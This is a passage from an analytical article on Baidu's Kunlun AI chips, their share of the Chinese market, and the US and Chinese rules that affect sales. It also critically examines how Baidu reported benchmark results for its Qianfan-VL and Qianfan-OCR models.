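The M100, reportedly the first Kunlun chip made with only Chinese suppliers, has slightly less HBM than its predecessor, the P800, which has 96 GB, the same as the H20. Kunlunxin may have chosen less memory to keep the price down, since it advertises the M100 as good value. A shortage of Chinese memory may also be a reason. The research group Epoch AI calls HBM the key bottleneck in Huawei's chip production and expects China's output to grow, but not enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

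Processors are also a problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes poor yields on the 7-nanometre-class processes at SMIC, China's largest foundry, meaning that many of the dies are unusable. "All-domestic" may not cover the factory's machines, since SemiAnalysis notes that production of Huawei's chips relies on equipment from the US, the Netherlands and Japan.

On 12 November 2026, Baidu said that the M100 was on the market as planned, according to 东方财富网's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026). In September, the chip had been added to an official list of AI chips certified as secure and reliable, which removed one obstacle to selling it to the government bodies and state companies that are replacing foreign technology.

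The M100 is mainly for running finished models, so the M300 will be the test of how well Baidu's new chips can train models. TrendForce's *Baidu Rolls Out Kunlun Roadmap, M100 & M300 AI Chips Arrive 2026–2027* (2025) says the M300 is for very large multimodal models, which handle images or video as well as text. Baidu still plans to release it in 2027 but has not published its specifications.

Baidu also plans to link 1,024 chips into a supernode of eight cabinets, which it says will support training a model with 5 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the plans told the newspaper behind the 东方财富网 article that these would be M300s. The supernode would use Chinese optical connections between chips, but its general-purpose processors could come from Intel or AMD as well as the Chinese company Hygon.

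Until the M300 arrives, Baidu's training on its own chips depends on the P800. If Kunlunxin had about three years' supply of dies in early 2025, they would last until around 2028 at the rate of use the company expected then, or less time if demand is higher.

### Market share and the rules on both sides

Kunlunxin is still a small supplier. The table below uses the market research firm IDC's estimates of 2025 AI accelerator card shipments in China, as published by 凤凰网. The last two rows and the percentages are calculated from those estimates.

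| Supplier | Cards shipped in China, 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 3% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% |
| Other Chinese suppliers | about 340,000 | 9% |
| Foreign suppliers | about 2.35 million | 59% |

Kunlunxin shipped about 7% of the Chinese suppliers' cards, and Huawei shipped seven times as many as Kunlunxin. A cluster of 5,000 P800s, like the one Baidu used for Qianfan-VL, equals about 4% of Kunlunxin's shipments for the year. One P800 does 16-bit arithmetic more than twice as fast as an Nvidia H20, so Kunlunxin's share of computing power could be larger than its 3% share of all cards, depending on which Nvidia chips Chinese companies bought.

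Customers other than its parent provided more than half of Kunlunxin's revenue in 2025, according to TrendForce. 东方财富网 reports that Tencent is one of them, while ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has denied having a purchasing deal.

How much these customers need Kunlun chips depends partly on US policy. A US rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 made it easier to get licences to sell some chips to China, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. The easier process covers chips with a "total processing power" below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, according to Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors*. The US government also imposed a 25% tariff on advanced AI chips imported for uses outside the US technology supply chain.

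Total processing power is roughly a chip's speed in TFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. For the P800, that is 345 × 16, or 5,520. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processing speed and more memory, comes to about 15,800, making it nearly three times as fast as the P800. Chinese companies can apply to buy the H200, but each sale needs US approval.

Beijing may not want Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's chips. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Liu argues in *Why China Doesn’t Want to Buy More Nvidia Chips* that China will have more AI chips than its companies need for the next five years, partly because local chipmakers are catching up. That forecast is hard to reconcile with the HBM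 shortage that Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis describe.

When the US rule came out, Mayer Brown was unsure how willing China would be to accept American AI chips, and noted continuing concern in Congress about selling them. The official list that the M100 joined in September 2026 shows that Beijing was still steering public buyers towards approved chips. Beijing's decision on private companies matters more to Kunlunxin, because companies that can import H200s have little technical reason to train on P800s. Otherwise, they have to choose among Huawei, Kunlunxin and their Chinese competitors.

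## Whether the benchmark claims hold up

Both Baidu's case for its chips and the narrower reading depend on how good the models were. A poor model would show only that thousands of P800s could keep running for a few weeks. By Baidu's figures, the 70B model is strong at mathematics, roughly level with the best open models of mid-2025 at reading documents, and weak on general questions. Several of its leads shrink or disappear when rivals' published scores replace the ones Baidu measured for them.

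### How Baidu tested the models

Baidu ran the tests itself with VLMEvalKit, an open-source toolkit for running different models on the same benchmark questions. Baidu compared Qianfan-VL with two other open-weight families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, which comes from the project that supplied Qianfan-VL's vision encoder.

Baidu scored most benchmarks with fixed rules that extract the answer from the model's output and check it. For mathematics, open-ended questions and tasks with strict formats, it used one of its own models, Ernie-4.5-Turbo-VL, as the judge. Dong and colleagues say the judge was more than 95% accurate in manual checks.

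Baidu's use of its own judge is probably less of a problem than it sounds. If the judge misgrades 5% of answers at random, a true 10-point gap between two models shows up as 9 points, so random errors make leads look smaller. Only a bias towards Baidu's models would inflate their scores, and there is little sign of one. The 70B model did worst on MMVet, where answers are open-ended and a judge has the most freedom.

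| Benchmark | What it tests | Qianfan-VL-70B | InternVL3-78B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCBench | Chinese culture | 80.98 | 70.78 | 73.73 |
| ScienceQA | School science | 98.76 | 97.17 | 92.51 |
| MMStar | Questions that need the image to answer | 69.47 | 66.07 | 66.00 |
| ChartQA | Questions about charts | 89.60 | 82.04 | 87.16 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with figures | 78.60 | 70.10 | 73.90 |
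| MathVision | Competition mathematics with figures | 50.29 | 34.80 | 39.34 |
| OCRBench | Reading text, out of 1,000 | 873 | 847 | 874 |
| DocVQA | Questions about scanned documents | 94.75 | 83.82 | 95.75 |
| MMMU | University-level exam questions | 58.33 | 60.78 | 65.78 |
| MMVet | Open-ended questions combining several skills | 57.34 | 78.90 | 75.69 |

The 70B model leads all rivals, including the smaller ones, on the first six benchmarks. In the abstract, Baidu claims "significant advantages" in document reading and cites the OCRBench and DocVQA scores, but neither score is the highest in Baidu's own tables. Three rivals beat the 70B model's 873 on OCRBench. The highest score, 883, belongs to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model a tenth the size. A gap of ten questions out of 1,000 could be due to chance, so the 70B model is about level with the leaders, which is still a modest result for a model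 built to read documents.

Dong and colleagues blame the low MMMU and MMVet scores on limited coverage of general knowledge, and suggest adding more training data that mixes images and text on general subjects. This explanation is more plausible for MMMU than for MMVet. InternVL3-8B beats Qianfan-VL-70B by 23 points on MMVet, and an 8B model probably does not have that much more general knowledge than one built on Llama 3.1 70B. Training on short, strictly formatted answers may have hurt Qianfan-VL's performance on open-ended questions, though Baidu did not test this.

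### Discrepancies in Baidu's documents

The general benchmark table has 16 rows in the technical report but only 12 in the *Qianfan-VL* repository. The missing rows are MMMU, MMVet, RealWorldQA (questions about everyday scenes) and Q-Bench1 (judging image quality), the only four on which the 70B model finished outside the top two. The chance of removing exactly those four rows at random is 1 in 1,820.

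Baidu published all 16 rows of scores in the technical report and on the model cards, but a reader who sees only the repository gets a table in which the 70B model always ranks first or second.

In the repository's mathematics table, the columns labelled Qwen2.5-VL contain the scores that the technical report gives to InternVL3, and the columns labelled InternVL3 contain numbers that don't appear in the report. The mistake makes Baidu's models look better. On one of Baidu's in-house test sets, the 70B model leads Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 16 points in the report but by 33 in the repository. The report's labels are probably right, because its mathematics scores for Qwen2.5-VL are close to those other researchers have published.

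If the third set of scores also comes from InternVL3, perhaps from an earlier test, then InternVL3-8B scored 19.38 on ChartQA Pro, a harder set of chart questions, in one Baidu test and 37.32 in another. A gap that large would show how unstable such scores are.

There are smaller errors too. The *Qianfan-VL* cards for the 70B and 8B models both give the 70B model's MMVet score as 67.34, ten points above the figure in the technical report. One of the two figures is presumably a typing error, but even 67.34 is below Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 70.64. The report's text and tables also differ on several scores, mostly by less than a point.

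### Baidu's scores for its rivals

A developer testing a competitor's model has little reason to spend time getting the best results from it. Readers can check Baidu's results for InternVL3 against those in that model's own technical report, *InternVL3* (2025). InternVL3's developers also used VLMEvalKit for most tests.

| Benchmark | InternVL3-8B, Baidu's test | InternVL3-8B, own report | InternVL3-78B, Baidu's test | InternVL3-78B, own report | Qianfan-VL-70B |
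|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 92.04 | 92.7 | 83.82 | 95.4 | 94.75 |
| ChartQA | 85.76 | 86.6 | 82.04 | 89.7 | 89.60 |
| OCRBench | 881 | 880 | 847 | 906 | 873 |
| MMStar | 68.40 | 68.2 | 66.07 | 72.5 | 69.47 |
| MathVista | 69.50 | 71.6 | 70.10 | 79.0 | 78.60 |
| MathVision | 29.61 | 29.3 | 34.80 | 43.1 | 50.29 |
| MMMU | 56.11 | 62.7 | 60.78 | 72.2 | 58.33 |

Baidu's scores for the 8B version are close to the published ones on everything except MMMU. Its scores for the 78B version are between 6 and 12 points too low on every row. (The DocVQA comparison is slightly loose, because Baidu used the validation questions and the InternVL developers used the test questions.)

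Baidu's figures for InternVL3-78B also look odd on their own. InternVL3-8B beats it on 15 of the 22 general and document benchmarks in the technical report, including DocVQA, where it leads by eight points. Something probably went wrong when Baidu ran the 78B model. The cause could have been a software fault, a limit on image resolution or answers that were cut short, but Baidu's documents don't give enough detail to tell.

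Baidu's team seems to have had the published scores. Its general table includes RefCOCO, which tests whether a model can find an object from a description. For three of the four rival models, Baidu's figure matches the average of the eight RefCOCO scores in *InternVL3* to two decimal places, and the fourth is off by 0.01. Baidu evidently copied that row instead of running the test. It could have noticed that its other results for InternVL3-78B were far below those in the same paper.

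The gaps for Qwen2.5-VL-72B are smaller. *InternVL3*, which takes some of its results from other sources, reports 70.8 on MMStar, 89.5 on ChartQA and 885 on OCRBench, while Baidu measured 66.00, 87.16 and 874. Both report about 39.3 on MathVision.

With the published scores, the 70B model loses its lead on MMStar to both rivals. It effectively ties InternVL3-78B on ChartQA and MathVista, where the scores are within half a point. It keeps a seven-point lead on MathVision, where its 50.29 also beats the 48.1 that *InternVL3* lists for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. The InternVL developers published no CCBench or ScienceQA results in their main tables, so only Baidu's tests support those two leads.

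Published scores are not neutral either, because every developer wants its own model to look good and can choose settings that suit it. Some of the choices that matter are:

- **Reasoning.** Baidu turned on chain of thought for its mathematics tests, where it usually helps, but doesn't say how it prompted the rivals. A difference in prompting may also explain why both InternVL3 models scored so much lower on MMMU in Baidu's tests.
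- **Number of attempts.** The InternVL developers also tried generating eight answers and having another model pick the best. This raised InternVL3-8B from 29.3 to 37.5 on MathVision, although it lowered the 78B version from 43.1 to 40.8.
- **Image size.** A lower limit on the number of tiles blurs small print, which hurts most on documents.
- **Answer format.** A rule that expects two words may reject a full sentence containing them. This could be why InternVL3-78B got only 35.58 in Baidu's test on OCRVQA, which asks about book covers, when it scored 83.52 on reading text in photographs.

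Baidu's most convincing claim is its lead on MathVision, because the scores it reports for three of the four rivals match the published ones. The benchmark has about 3,000 problems, so a seven-point lead is too large to be luck. The DeepSeek-R1 solutions in Baidu's training data account for some of the lead.

### What the specialist stage added

Comparing finished models doesn't show how much of their ability came from Baidu's training and how much from the starting weights. Baidu's test of stage 3, the specialist stage, comes closer to showing this because the team trained one version with the stage and one without it, keeping the data for the other three stages the same.

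| Test | Without stage 3 | With stage 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 93.67 | 94.13 | 0.46 |
| AI2D (school science diagrams) | 84.59 | 85.33 | 0.74 |
| ChartQA | 86.68 | 88.00 | 1.32 |
| MathVista | 75.50 | 77.10 | 1.60 |
| MathVision | 45.52 | 51.54 | 6.02 |
| Handwriting (in-house) | 75.69 | 83.89 | 8.20 |
| Mathematics set A (in-house) | 59.28 | 77.28 | 18.00 |

All 16 tests in the full comparison improved, which would be very unlikely if the stage did nothing. But the gains on public document benchmarks are small, and the largest are on private tests that nobody else can run. This pattern could be innocent, since Baidu designed the stage for its customers' tasks, which its private tests presumably resemble. But the training data may also have resembled the tests too closely.

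The 18-point gain needs particular caution. The experimental model scored 77.28 on set A, while the released 70B model scored 71.78. Dong and colleagues don't state the experimental model's size, but its mathematics scores are far above the 8B model's, so it was almost certainly a 70B version. Two similar versions can therefore differ by more than five points on this test.

The experiment also lacks a control. The version that included stage 3 was trained on 0.32 trillion more tokens than the other, about 12% more, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training. A third version, trained on the same amount of additional general data instead of stage 3, would have separated the two effects.

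*Qianfan-OCR* (2026), Baidu's technical report on a later document model, describes retraining Qianfan-VL-8B with different stages left out. The model trained with the full sequence averaged 84.39 over several OCR benchmarks. The average was 0.92 points lower without stage 3 and 4.32 points lower without stage 2. With both left out, it fell to 71.37. By comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 79.30.

Most of the improvement in reading text came from the huge, OCR-heavy general training stage. This is also the better evidence that Baidu's training on Kunlun chips added a lot to what Meta and the InternVL project had already achieved. A model with the same starting weights that had only learned to connect images to language and follow instructions scored 13 points lower.

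### Outside tests

No outside group appears to have published an evaluation of Qianfan-VL, and later studies have tended to test its rivals. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares how well models understand text shown as an image with how well they understand ordinary text. It covers more than a dozen open model families, including InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL but not Qianfan-VL. The study used VLMEvalKit with each developer's recommended settings, which would be a fairer way to repeat Baidu's comparison.

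Another outside study partly supports Baidu's results for InternVL3. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives InternVL3-78B a score of 0.291, against 0.514 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, so other researchers have evidently also found that the model can do badly on documents. But their test covers many languages, so it doesn't explain a low score on DocVQA, which is in English.

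Low interest may be one reason for the lack of independent tests. The Hugging Face model cards showed about 2,000 downloads a month for the 8B model and 64 for the 70B model, though not necessarily for the same month. The weights, toolkit and public benchmarks are available, so anyone with a few large GPUs could still check most of Baidu's results, except those on the two in-house mathematics sets.

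### Qianfan-OCR and the current state of document reading

Other models soon overtook Qianfan-VL. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), published two months after Baidu's release, lists a score of 78.7 on MMStar for Alibaba's largest new model with reasoning turned on, nine points above Qianfan-VL-70B.

Baidu moved to much smaller models for documents. Qianfan-OCR, released in March 2026, has 4 billion parameters. It combines Qianfan-VL's vision encoder with a newer Alibaba language model, Qwen3-4B, so it also relies on another company's weights. It scores 880 on OCRBench, slightly more than the 70B model, and 92.8 on DocVQA, slightly less. The 70B model is clearly better when reading a chart also takes reasoning, scoring 52.00 on ChartQA Pro against Qianfan-OCR's 42.9.

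Qianfan-OCR's main result is 93.12 on OmniDocBench v1.5, which tests whether a model can convert a whole page into structured text. The score is the average of three marks out of 100, for text, formulas and tables. It was the highest among models that do the whole job in one pass, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 90.33 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B at 87.02. This comparison is more trustworthy than the one for Qianfan-VL, because Baidu took the rivals' scores from the benchmark's official leaderboard and other developers' papers. Baidu did not include Qianfan-VL in the comparison, so it is unknown how much Qianfan-OCR improves on it.

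PaddleOCR-VL 1.5, another Baidu model, scored even higher, at 94.50. It first finds the blocks on a page and then reads each one. *PaddleOCR VL 1.6* reports that the model's successor has since set a new record on v1.5 of the benchmark and scored 96.33% on the newer v1.6.

OCR systems now read clean pages almost perfectly but still do poorly on damaged ones. On another benchmark, OlmOCR Bench, Qianfan-OCR scores 99.6 on the basic category and 42.0 on old scans, which is the highest old-scan score among the ten systems compared in the paper *Qianfan-OCR*.

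Baidu trained Qianfan-OCR on 1,024 Kunlun P800s, and this time it gave enough detail to estimate the chips' utilization. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on 2.85 trillion tokens takes about 6.8 × 10²² FLOP by the usual formula. The 1,024 P800s could do 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP in a week at peak speed. Baidu says all four training stages finish within a week, so utilization must have been at least about 32%, slightly above Huawei's figure for Pangu Ultra MoE.

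Baidu's timings may be rough. It also says that repeating the last two stages takes about a day, which would require utilization above 60% if each repeat used all 800 billion tokens of stage 3. The 32% figure may also be too high for Qianfan-VL's run, because high utilization is easier to reach on a cluster a fifth the size.
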